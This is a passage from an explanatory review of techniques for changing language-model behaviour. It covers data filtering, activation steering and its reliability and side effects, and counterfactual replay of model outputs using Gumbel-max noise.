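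A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, so it complements filtering, but every combination O'Brien and colleagues tested failed when they both retrained the model and put the relevant text in its prompt.

Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites one that caught 98% of its target material, but only 44% of what it removed was that material, and it discarded over 8% of the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents, so it filters individual tokens instead. *ConceptGuard* (2026) points out that removing a concept from the data also removes its benign uses, so even a perfect filter would have a drawback where knowledge has both good and bad uses.

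Developers can also intervene during pretraining. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with active suppression of the subject, which more than doubled resistance to relearning compared with filtering alone or with RMU, at every model size tested. *Pristine Models* (2026) isolates restricted concepts while an image generator is learning. In a test with dogs as the restricted concept, a classifier recognised no dogs in the generator's output, and the generator covered more of the variety of permitted images than the best unlearning method (a score of 0.72 against 0.56). This approach works only for concepts that the developer knows to restrict before training begins, so later restrictions still require unlearning.

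## How does activation steering work, and how reliable is it?

Activation steering adds a vector to the residual stream while a model runs. On average, this usually shifts behaviour in the intended direction, but it often fails or has the opposite effect on individual inputs. Prompting the model for the desired behaviour often works better.

### A vector from two averages

The usual method, contrastive activation addition, starts with pairs of texts that differ in the trait the developer wants to change. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives an example for short-sightedness. A prompt offers a choice between (A) 100 dollars after a week and (B) 10 dollars right now. One copy of the prompt ends with the answer "B" and another with "A". The program runs the model on both copies and saves the residual stream at the answer token, at one chosen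 layer. After doing this for many questions, it computes

v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

To steer the model, the program replaces the activation h at that layer with

h' = h + αv

where α sets the strength. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with a mean of (3, 1) for short-sighted answers and (1, 1) for patient ones. Then v = (2, 0). With α = 1, an activation of (1.5, 4) becomes (3.5, 4), so the first number rises and the second stays the same. A negative α pushes the model towards patience.

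Averaging removes differences that have nothing to do with the trait. The two answers in a pair also have different option letters. If the second number in the example depends on the letter, one pair might differ by (2, 3) and another, with the options swapped, by (2, −3). Their average is (2, 0), so the letter's effect cancels out. Braun found that for most traits, a vector from 150 pairs pointed in nearly the same direction as one from 500 (a cosine similarity above 0.95).

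### Choosing the layer and the strength

The formula doesn't determine the layer or the strength, so developers usually try several of each. Middle layers tend to work best. Early layers mostly process grammar and local meaning, while a vector added near the end has few layers left to act on it. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, found that the best layer was most often 20 in Qwen3-8B and 15 in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Their full search covered five layers and six strengths, and could take 10 hours or more on one processor for a single trait.

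The steering strength can also vary from token to token, and *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes several rules for setting it. One compares the next-token probabilities with and without steering, and steers only weakly where they differ little. Another steers harder when a probe detects less of the desired trait in the activations. The simplest rules steer only the first few tokens or gradually reduce the strength as the text goes on.

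### Vectors from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can supply steering vectors without any contrasting pairs. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given token:

z = σ(h W_enc + b_enc)

rebuilt h = z W_dec + b_dec

Each entry of z measures how active one feature is, and the matching row of W_dec is that feature's direction in the residual stream. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept, such as baseball.

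To steer with feature f, the program can set its activity to a chosen value c and keep whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Most terms then cancel, leaving

h' = h + (c − z_f) d_f

where d_f is the feature's direction. This is the ordinary steering rule, except that the push is weaker when the feature is already active.

The autoencoder doesn't label its features, so someone has to work out what they mean. Developers often use a language model to generate a likely label from the texts that activate a feature. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead matched features to the tags that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had put on their posts. Steering can then test the label. If strengthening the "baseball" feature makes the model write about baseball, the label is probably right.

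### Learned interventions and weight arithmetic

A difference of means separates two sets of activations, but it may not be the vector that changes the output most effectively. A developer can instead learn the intervention by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights frozen and minimising the ordinary next-token loss on texts that show the trait. One such method, LoReFT, learns two small matrices R and A and a vector b:

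h' = h + Rᵀ(Ah + b − Rh)

Here Rh extracts a few numbers from the activation h, Ah + b gives their target values, and Rᵀ maps the difference back to the activation space, where it is added to h. The change has low rank, as in LoRA, but it applies to the activations instead of the weights. It also depends on h, so it varies with the input.

Weight arithmetic applies the idea of a steering vector to the weights. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model to show a trait and subtracts the original weights:

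Δ = fine-tuned weights − original weights

new weights = original weights + βΔ

A positive β adds the trait and a negative β is meant to reduce it. Nutter and colleagues' grafting method for false beliefs is a version of this. Adding βΔ to a layer's weight matrix changes the layer's output by βΔk, which depends on the input k, whereas a fixed steering vector adds the same amount every time. Subtracting Δ works as intended only if the opposite change in the weights has the opposite effect on behaviour. This is approximately true for very small changes, but later layers can respond quite differently to large ones.

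### How often steering has the intended effect

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested difference-of-means vectors on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each set covering a different trait or attitude. For each set, they computed a vector from 250 training examples and applied it to 500 new questions. They measured how much steering changed the difference in logits between the answer that shows the trait and the one that doesn't.

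Steering made the desired answer more likely on average, but less likely on about a third of the questions. For individual traits, this share ranged from 3% to 50%. A vector that has the opposite of its intended effect on half the questions gives a developer very little control, even if the average improves.

Changing the training prompts did not make steering reliable. Braun and colleagues tried seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an answer, an instruction to show or avoid the trait, or five worked examples. None was clearly best, and traits that were hard to steer with one type were usually hard to steer with the others.

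Some of this unreliability can be predicted before steering the model. Braun and colleagues measured how closely the difference within each training pair aligned with the final vector. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals for traits with closer alignment. In the two-number example, differences of (2, 3) and (2, −3) produce the same vector as differences that are all (2, 0), but their cosine similarity with it is only 0.55 instead of 1. Steering also tended to be more reliable when the vector's direction better separated activations with the trait from those without it.

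Both predictors need only the original model and the training pairs, so a developer can use them before steering the model. But the evidence comes from one older model, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, and from questions with two possible answers. The predictors also rank whole traits, so they don't identify the individual questions on which steering will fail.

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) studied whether steering methods work on models their inventors hadn't tested. Two of the methods are meant to replace the examples in a prompt with a change to the model's activations. Given a few pairs of countries and capitals, for example, a model can infer that it should name the capital of the next country. A function vector is a sum of average outputs from the attention heads that contribute most to this ability, and it is added to the residual stream when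 the prompt contains no examples. A task vector is an activation saved from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the residual stream at one layer.

One study tested function vectors and task vectors on 11 tasks and up to 36 models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. With the original settings, function vectors reached at least 90% of the accuracy of prompting with five examples in only 20% of model-task combinations. Searching over steering strengths and numbers of attention heads raised this to 52%, compared with 35% for task vectors. These figures are optimistic because they use the best layer for each combination. The best layer also varied widely between models and tasks, so settings that worked on one model were poor predictors of what would work on another.

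The third method, DoLa, favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last, instead of adding a vector. It rests on the theory that factual knowledge emerges in late layers. Da Silva and colleagues tried it on 10 models, using questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. It clearly helped only the first Llama model and Pythia, and it lowered the accuracy of a Qwen model with 72 billion weights from 44% to 39%. In the models whose layers they examined, correct and incorrect answers became likely at the same layer, so comparing layers did little to distinguish them. They did not test difference-of-means vectors, but their results are a good reason to retest any steering method on each new model.

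### Traits that resist steering

Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits using persona vectors, which are difference-of-means vectors for character traits. They instructed each model to show or avoid a trait, then averaged the activations over each set of answers. An LLM judge scored how strongly the steered model showed the trait, from 0 to 100. They called a trait steerable if its score was below 70 without steering and rose by at least 10 points at the highest steering strength.

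| Model | Already strong without steering | Steerable | Resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 18 | 5 |

The table leaves out one trait, "evil", for gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the examples needed to compute a vector. A vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model partly worked, so it may be possible to find a vector for a trait another way when one method fails.

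Exaggerated styles such as hyperbole were among the easiest to increase. All nine task-related traits, such as being goal-oriented, were already strong in both models and barely changed. The scale partly explains this, since a trait that starts at 70 can gain at most 30 points. The gains are also averages over all the layers tested, so a trait could count as resistant even if steering at one layer worked well. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b to judge the answers, including its own, and did not compare the vectors with random ones of the same length.

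Steering can also fail when vectors are combined. When Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards two traits at once, the model expressed both well in 64 of 171 pairs. In 40 pairs, each trait scored over 20 points lower than when steered alone.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well many methods could make two Gemma models mention each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while following unrelated instructions. An LLM judge scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

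They also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text. In the table, a detection score of 1 means the method always ranks texts with the concept above those without it, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
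| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns a single vector for both detection and steering. It came much closer to fine-tuning than the other single-vector methods did. Learning from the output helps because a direction that reveals a concept does not necessarily make the model talk about it. The linear probe, for example, was among the best detectors but among the worst at steering.

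Prompting also gained more from a larger model. Its average score rose from about 0.71 on the 2-billion-weight Gemma model to 1.07 on the 9-billion-weight one, while the score for difference-of-means vectors stayed at about 0.24. This isn't surprising, since developers train assistants to follow instructions.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that *AxBench* underrates sparse autoencoders because its feature labels are poor. With their own labels, and a separate steering strength for each feature, autoencoder steering came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench*. But their concepts came from Stack Exchange tags, which are simpler than the original labels, and prompting also scored higher on them than on the original concepts. Since the LoRA score comes from the original concepts, the comparison probably favors the autoencoders. Prompting still outperformed autoencoder steering, and Jørgensen and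 Hansen describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) narrows the gap between steering and prompting by imitating what a prompt does to the activations. A prompt affects some tokens more than others, so the method learns to estimate a separate steering strength for each token from the activations. It outperformed earlier steering methods and compared well with prompting on *AxBench*, but prompting was better for complex instructions. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) points out that steering has been compared less often with fine-tuning, and describes its main attraction as local, reversible control without changing the weights.

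### Why too much strength breaks the text

Very strong steering can make the rest of the activation negligible. Transformer layers rescale the residual stream before they use it, so they respond mainly to its direction. In the two-number example, rescaling (1, 1) to length 1 gives about (0.71, 0.71). Adding v = (2, 0) with α = 10 gives (21, 1), which rescales to about (1.00, 0.05). The second number, which might carry the user's question, is now close to zero. Later layers also receive activations unlike those in training, so their outputs may make no sense.

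Wu and colleagues found that every increase in steering strength made the models worse at following instructions. In earlier layers, even the concept score eventually fell. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) likewise reports that text from Qwen3.6-27B became less coherent as uniform steering grew stronger.

Broken text can also mislead a developer who measures only the target behaviour. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B towards harmful answers. Measured misalignment was low under weak steering because the vector had little effect, and low again under strong steering because the output had degenerated into repeated markers or almost nothing. Without a separate check on coherence, a developer could mistake the strongly steered model for a safe one.

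Predicting the effect of a given steering strength is difficult even in the simplest case. If the vector is added after the last layer, and we ignore rescaling, the gap between two logits changes in proportion to the strength α, but the probabilities do not. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the desired one starts with a logit 4 lower than the other, and each unit of α closes the gap by 2. The desired answer's probability at strengths 0 to 4 is then 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The same increase in strength changes the probability much more in the middle of this range than at the ends.

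When steering is applied lower in the network, the later layers add further distortions. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) fitted curves to the effects of different strengths and rejected a proportional relationship. A developer therefore can't assume that doubling the strength will double the effect. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) offers a theory of how strength changes token probabilities, but notes that developers still choose the strength by ad hoc tuning.

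*Look Before You Steer* (2026) comes closer to a practical forecast for sparse autoencoders. It found that the steering strength a feature needs correlates with how densely other features' directions are packed around its own, which a developer can calculate before steering. The correlation was strongest in early and middle layers and weakened towards the output. The size of the activations also matters. In a model with 2 billion weights, they were about 2.5 times as large at layer 24 as at layer 22. The researchers scaled their steering to the size of the activations, so the same settings pushed about 2.5 times as hard at layer 24 and made the text incoherent.

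### Is a trait really a direction?

Steering with a fixed vector relies on the linear representation hypothesis, that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations. The further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. For steering to work well, the direction also has to be the same in different contexts, and moving along it should not change how strongly other concepts are present.

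The best-known evidence that models represent concepts as directions comes from older research on word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". In language models, researchers have found directions for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, and moving activations along them changes the model's behaviour accordingly.

Braun also reviews evidence against the hypothesis. Some small networks distinguish items by the length of a vector rather than its direction, so moving further along a line changes which item the vector represents instead of making it stronger. Other concepts seem to lie on curves or need several dimensions. Braun concludes that concepts are almost certainly not all directions, but that directions are a useful approximation for some.

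Braun attributes the unreliability of steering mainly to traits that don't fit a single direction. This is plausible, but low agreement between training pairs can have a simpler cause. In the earlier example, the trait was perfectly linear, and the pairs that differed by (2, 3) and (2, −3) agreed poorly only because the answer letter varied. Braun cites Tan and colleagues, who found that models' preferences for particular answer tokens explained part of the unreliability.

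Successful steering is also weak evidence that a vector matches the model's own representation of a trait. Braun and colleagues tested seven types of prompts for producing steering vectors. For the same trait, different types produced vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, which is almost perpendicular, yet the vectors steered about equally well on average.

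## What else changes when a model is steered?

Steering a model towards one behaviour usually changes others too. A model steered to answer only what was asked, for instance, may also give fewer examples. Researchers can partly predict the direction of these side effects before steering, but not their size. Attempts to prevent them have had mixed success.

### Measuring the side effects

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied 67 behaviours, such as asking clarifying questions, using analogies and showing empathy. They computed a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour in three models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the intended behaviour, and they analysed side effects only for those.

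For each vector, they first found the range of strengths at which the model still wrote coherent text. They then generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at each of five strengths. The prompts ranged from coding problems to angry customer messages. This variety matters because a behaviour such as empathy can only change where the prompt gives an opportunity for it. An LLM judge scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a 1–4 scale.

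For each prompt, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the judge's score s to the steering strength α:

slope = Σ (α − ᾱ) s / Σ (α − ᾱ)²

Here ᾱ is the average strength, and the sums cover the 20 answers to that prompt. The average slope over all prompts is one entry in a cross-effect matrix, which has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Multiplying an entry by the width of the strength range gives the total change in score. For example, if the score rises steadily from 2.0 to 2.4 as the strength increases from −0.02 to 0.02, the slope is 10 and the total change is 0.4 points.

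Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest exceeded 1 point. In a small control test, random vectors changed the scores by about 0.007 points, so the side effects don't come merely from disturbing the activations.

A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in the matrix. Some vectors made the models give more examples, background and unrequested suggestions, while others made them terse. Length explained at most 19% of the variation in the effects, so the pattern doesn't seem to come only from the judge giving longer answers higher scores on many behaviours. In unsteered answers, the strongest pattern explained only about 10% of the variance in scores, so the pattern in the matrix seems to come from steering rather than from overlap between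 the judge's instructions.

Developers can therefore expect many steering vectors to make answers fuller or terser, but 43 to 50% of the significant side effects came mostly from something other than this pattern.

### Why similar vectors are a poor guide

Developers often assume that steering with one vector will affect the behaviour controlled by another if the two point in similar directions, as measured by cosine similarity. Ong and colleagues found that cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects, and the best of several refined versions explained 23%. Some researchers check safety by measuring a vector's similarity to the model's refusal vector, but this similarity had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal.

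Part of the problem is that side effects can run in opposite directions. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18 to 26% had opposite signs like this. Cosine similarity is symmetric:

cos(v_A, v_B) = cos(v_B, v_A)

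A symmetric score makes the same prediction for A's effect on B as for B's effect on A. If one effect is positive and the other negative, at least one prediction must be wrong.

Symmetry explains only part of cosine similarity's failure. A symmetric score that was otherwise perfect would still get 87 to 91% of the directions right, because it would get only one direction wrong in each opposite-signed pair.

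Much of a steering vector may have no effect on the output. If the later layers ignore the third number in an activation, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have identical effects, although their cosine similarity is 0.32. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that these ignored directions make up 86 to 94% of the activation space. This may help explain why Braun and colleagues could steer equally well with vectors that were almost perpendicular.

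### Forecasting side effects from ordinary text

Ong and colleagues' forecaster requires a steering vector for the behaviour the developer wants to change, but its other parts come from unsteered text. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers from each model, recorded the activations at two layers, and had the judge score the answers. By comparison, measuring the full matrix took about 128,000 answers per model.

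From the ordinary answers, they trained a linear probe r for each behaviour, which estimates the judge's score from the activations at the later layer. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts the later layer's activations from those at the layer where steering takes place. In Gemma-3-4B, these were layers 20 and 16. The forecast for steering A's effect on B is

predicted effect = ⟨W v_A, r_B⟩

The matrix W is used to estimate the steering vector's form at the later layer. The angle brackets mean multiplying the matching entries of two vectors and adding the products. Here, the sign of the result indicates whether the change will raise or lower the probe's estimate of B.

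For example, let A be thoroughness and B be disclosing uncertainty, and suppose activations have only two numbers:

v_A = (1, 0), v_B = (0.6, 0.8)

r_A = (1, −1), r_B = (0, 1)

W has rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 1)

Then W v_A = (1, 0.5), and its product with r_B is 0.5, so steering towards thoroughness should increase disclosure. W v_B = (0.6, 1.1), and its product with r_A is 0.6 − 1.1 = −0.5, so steering towards disclosure should reduce thoroughness. The cosine similarity of the two steering vectors is 0.6 in both directions. The two forecasts can differ because the forecaster uses a steering vector for the steered behaviour and a probe for the measured behaviour.

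### How good the forecasts are

Ong and colleagues tested the forecaster by holding out one steered behaviour at a time, ranking its predicted effects on the other behaviours, and comparing that ranking with the measured one. The table gives the rank correlations across the three models.

| Method | What it needs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Steering vectors | 0.14 to 0.28 |
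| Probe without W | Unsteered text | 0.25 to 0.34 |
| Full forecaster | Unsteered text | 0.35 to 0.39 |
| Copying the most similar vector's measured effects | Cross-effect matrix | 0.47 to 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | Repeated measurements | 0.83 to 0.91 |

When they held out a measured behaviour instead, the forecaster's correlations were 0.27 to 0.37 across the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably, and 0.16 to 0.30 across all 67.

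Copying from a similar vector works better because vectors that point in similar directions tend to have similar effects on other behaviours, though their similarity is a poor predictor of how they affect each other. A developer who already has a cross-effect matrix for a model should therefore use it.

The forecaster also predicts whether each behaviour will increase or decrease, which is the hardest kind of forecast. Among the largest tenth of its predicted effects, it got the direction right in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. But cosine similarity scored 66 to 75% on the same test, and the difference could be due to chance. The forecaster has a clearer advantage in ranking effects, and it can also make predictions for behaviours for which nobody has found a working steering vector.

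It misses most of the largest side effects. The largest tenth of its predicted effects included only 18 to 23% of the largest tenth of measured effects, although it got the direction right for at least 90% of those.

The forecaster ranks effects but doesn't estimate how many points a score will change. The size of an effect depends mainly on the measured behaviour, because some behaviours are easy to disturb. The measured behaviour alone explained 34 to 49% of the variance in effect size, compared with 5 to 15% for the steered behaviour. A list of the behaviours that other vectors had disturbed most identified large effects better than the forecaster did, but making the list requires steering experiments on the same model.

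Most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes. When Ong and colleagues steered the models and gave the probes the real change in activations instead of W's estimate, the correlations were only 0.33 to 0.45. Refitting the probes to measured side effects raised the correlations to between 0.65 and 0.70 for held-out vectors. A probe that recognises a behaviour in ordinary text may therefore predict poorly how steering will change that behaviour.

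All these results also rely on an LLM judge. A second judge ranked the answers much as the first did, but a human rater agreed closely enough to meet the researchers' standard on only 4 of 15 behaviours.

### Side effects on safety

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, measured side effects with 17 existing datasets instead of judging a long list of behaviours. They applied five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion weights. The targets were bias, harmfulness and hallucination, which means making things up or contradicting a supplied text. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

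entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)² over the datasets not targeted)

Squaring the changes stops gains on one dataset from cancelling losses on another. The largest changes were in social behaviours, such as flattering the user or prolonging a conversation, and in moral and political judgments. Reasoning changed by less than 2% on average, so a developer who tested only reasoning would miss most of the side effects.

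The direction of a side effect can also depend on the model and the steering method. Steering models not to contradict a supplied text made Gemma-2-2B's political answers more left-leaning and Llama-3.1-8B's more right-leaning. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama to invent fewer facts, one method also made it contradict supplied texts less often, while another made it do so more often. By contrast, Rinberg and colleagues measured similar average losses of knowledge across models after unlearning.

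*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides specificity into three parts. General specificity means keeping fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means keeping behaviours closely related to the target. Robust specificity means keeping those related behaviours under unusual or adversarial conditions. Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods on four models, either to reduce refusals of harmless requests or to make models follow a supplied text when it contradicts what they learned in training. The steered models mostly passed the ordinary checks but became less robust to misuse, even when the training examples were chosen to protect the related behaviour.

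Steering for the second purpose causes a similar problem, even when users are honest. Models steered to follow supplied text could still answer questions from memory when there was no text, but they became more likely to answer wrongly when the text was irrelevant or misleading. The original checks did not include such passages, so they did not detect the problem.

Other closely related behaviours are also hard to separate. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that making a model less likely to give in to unsupported objections can also make it worse at changing its answer for good reasons.

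### Making vectors perpendicular

A simple way to try to prevent side effects is to remove the overlap between steering vectors by making them perpendicular. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) proves that adjusting one concept's value in the activations then cannot overwrite another's. This guarantee does not extend to the behaviour that later layers produce from those activations.

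In the two-number example, removing the part of v_B that overlaps with v_A and rescaling the result to v_B's original length gives (0, 1). This vector has zero cosine similarity with v_A, but W leaves it unchanged, and its product with r_A is −1. Steering towards disclosing uncertainty would therefore reduce thoroughness twice as much as before.

Experiments also show that side effects can remain. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) tests several ways of separating vectors for the Big Five personality traits, and Ong and colleagues cite it as evidence that perpendicular vectors still interfere. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) trains the vectors one after another, adjusting each for the shifts that earlier ones cause. It reports more independent control of the traits, but leaves tests on models with 70 billion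 or more weights to future work.

### Protecting attention

Other methods try to protect whatever the model needs for unrelated tasks. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied steering inside the attention blocks. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and fetches more information from tokens whose keys match better. Adding a steering vector r to the query at strength λ changes the difference between the scores of tokens a and b by

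λ r · (k_a − k_b) / √d

where k_a and k_b are the tokens' keys and d is their length. The head may then pay less attention to a token it needs. In one example, a steered model said that a maths problem did not state the price of a pizza, although it did.

Preventing all such shifts almost eliminated the steering effect, so Luo and colleagues developed SKOP. It removes only the parts of r that most strongly move attention from important tokens to unimportant ones, and only in the 20% of heads most at risk. Their results on Llama-3.1-8B follow, with the maths and science scores averaged over four steering targets.

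| Method | Truthfulness when steered for it | School maths (%) | Science questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.1 | 75.2 | 66.3 |
| Ordinary query steering | 66.1 | 22.5 | 34.2 |
| SKOP | 65.9 | 66.6 | 65.0 |

SKOP kept over 95% of the steering effect and prevented most of the damage. When the model had to find a fact in a 16,000-token text, its accuracy was 97.8% without steering, 72.6% with ordinary query steering and 88.2% with SKOP. SKOP needs some example tasks to identify the important tokens, though 250 were enough to help substantially. It doesn't directly apply to steering the residual stream, which changes queries, keys and everything else at once.

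The losses without SKOP are much larger than those Goyal and Daumé found on ordinary tests. One likely reason is that Luo and colleagues chose the steering strength that worked best for the target, while Goyal and Daumé chose one that balanced the target against the behaviour they wanted to keep. Steering less strongly could probably also avoid some of the damage that SKOP prevents.

### Choosing the least disruptive change

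Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define the damage from moving an activation h to a new position x as the average squared change along all the other feature directions f:

damage = average of (f · (x − h))² = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

The matrix Σ records which directions the features use. Nguyen and colleagues estimate it from activations on ordinary text. Their method, COAST, moves an activation to a chosen cosine similarity with the steering vector while keeping its length fixed. Many positions meet both conditions, and COAST searches for the one that does the least damage.

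On one Qwen model, greater damage by this measure correlated with lower accuracy on all six ability tests, more strongly than −0.9 in each case. But each comparison included many steering strengths, and stronger steering would be expected to increase the damage and lower accuracy anyway. COAST did much better than adding a vector in the usual way. It did only slightly better than rotating the activation towards the vector, by at most about two percentage points in average steering success and less in average accuracy, and on some models it did slightly worse. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed.

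### Steering only when needed

Conditional steering applies the vector only to inputs that seem to need it. Siu and colleagues found that it usually reduced side effects without making steering less effective. It worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary prompts used to decide when to steer. Some serious side effects also remained. Llama still gave more biased and less moral answers when it was conditionally steered to avoid contradicting the texts it was given.

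Another precaution is to reject vectors that change the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions. Without this check, side effects often more than doubled, although steering sometimes worked better.

Prompting a model instead of steering it with a vector also has side effects. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prompted eight models to adopt 13 styles and had an LLM judge compare the answers with neutral ones. In everyday conversation, asking for a friendly style made six of the models noticeably less professional. How similar the style names were in meaning explained only about 13% of the variation in these effects. The researchers tried to correct selected side effects with further prompting, steering and two kinds of fine-tuning. These methods often restored the style that had suffered but commonly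 weakened the one the prompt had asked for.

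## What would this same output have been if the model had been changed?

Suppose a language model has written "I visited the Louvre, which is located in the heart of Paris", and a developer then edits the model so that it places the Louvre in Rome. If the developer runs the edited model on the same prompt, the text may change because of the edit or because of new random draws. Even the unedited model would probably write something different the second time. To learn what the edit does to this particular sentence, the developer has to keep the randomness fixed and change only the model. Researchers have a practical way of doing this, but its results depend on an assumption that no data can test.

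### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns what occurs together, such as how often texts about the Louvre also mention Paris. Intervention concerns what happens when someone changes something, such as how often the model writes "Rome" after the edit. Counterfactuals concern how one particular past event would have turned out if something had been different, such as what a sentence the model wrote before the edit would have been if the edit had been in place.

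Sampling new texts from a changed model answers only the second kind of question, because they share only the prompt with the old ones. Medicine has the same gap. A trial can show that a drug saves lives on average, but a malpractice case depends on whether one patient would have lived if the doctors had acted differently. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) uses this example to introduce the method that researchers later applied to language models.

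To answer a counterfactual question, we need a structural causal model, which describes each quantity as a fixed function of its causes and a noise variable that contains all the randomness. In Pearl's terms, we then infer the noise from what actually happened (abduction), make the change (action), and recompute the outcome with the same noise (prediction).

### Separating the model from its randomness

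Ravfogel and colleagues put a language model into this form with the Gumbel-max trick. For every token in the vocabulary, the program draws a random number g and adds it to the token's logit. It then picks the token with the largest sum:

next token = the token with the largest (logit + g)

g = −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1

Numbers made this way follow the Gumbel distribution. With them, the program picks each token with exactly the probability that softmax would give it, so the model's behaviour doesn't change. But all the randomness is now in g, and the model contributes only the logits.

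Suppose only two tokens are possible. The original model gives "Paris" a logit of 2 and "Rome" a logit of 1, and the edit swaps the two logits.

| Noise for Paris and Rome | Original sums | Original choice | Edited sums | Edited choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 2.3 and 1.5 | Paris | 1.3 and 2.5 | Rome |
| 1.8 and 0.1 | 3.8 and 1.1 | Paris | 2.8 and 2.1 | Paris |

The original model writes "Paris" in both cases. With the first noise, the edit would have changed the answer to "Rome". The second noise favours "Paris" so strongly that the edited model would still have written it.

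Over many draws, the original model writes "Paris" 73% of the time and the edited model 27%. The edit changes 63% of the original model's "Paris" outputs to "Rome" and leaves the other 37% unchanged. It also leaves every "Rome" output unchanged. These figures match the edited model's overall rate, since 37% of 73% is 27%.

### Recovering the noise from a finished text

If the program stored its noise when it wrote the text, the developer can reuse that noise. Usually only the text was saved, which constrains the noise but doesn't determine it exactly. At every position, the token in the text must have had the largest sum. Ravfogel and colleagues' algorithm, hindsight Gumbel sampling, randomly draws noise values that meet this condition, with the correct probabilities.

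Suppose the text in the two-token example contains "Paris". The program first draws the winning sum from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of exp(2) + exp(1), about 2.31, and gets 3.0. It then draws a sum for "Rome" from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's own logit, accepting only values below 3.0, and gets 1.4. Subtracting the logits leaves noise of 1.0 for "Paris" and 0.4 for "Rome". In the edited model the sums are 2.0 and 2.4, so the output would have been "Rome". Another run could recover different noise and leave "Paris" in place, so the method gives a range of possible counterfactuals with their probabilities.

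To replay a whole text, the program gives the edited model the same prompt and adds the recovered noise to its logits at each position. The logits depend on the counterfactual text so far, which may already differ from the original. If the counterfactual text is longer than the original, the program draws fresh noise for the extra positions.

If the logits haven't changed, the replay returns the original outcome with certainty, as *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) points out for this kind of model. Any difference between the two texts must therefore come from the change to the model, whereas two fresh samples can differ even when the model is the same.

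### Measuring side effects one text at a time

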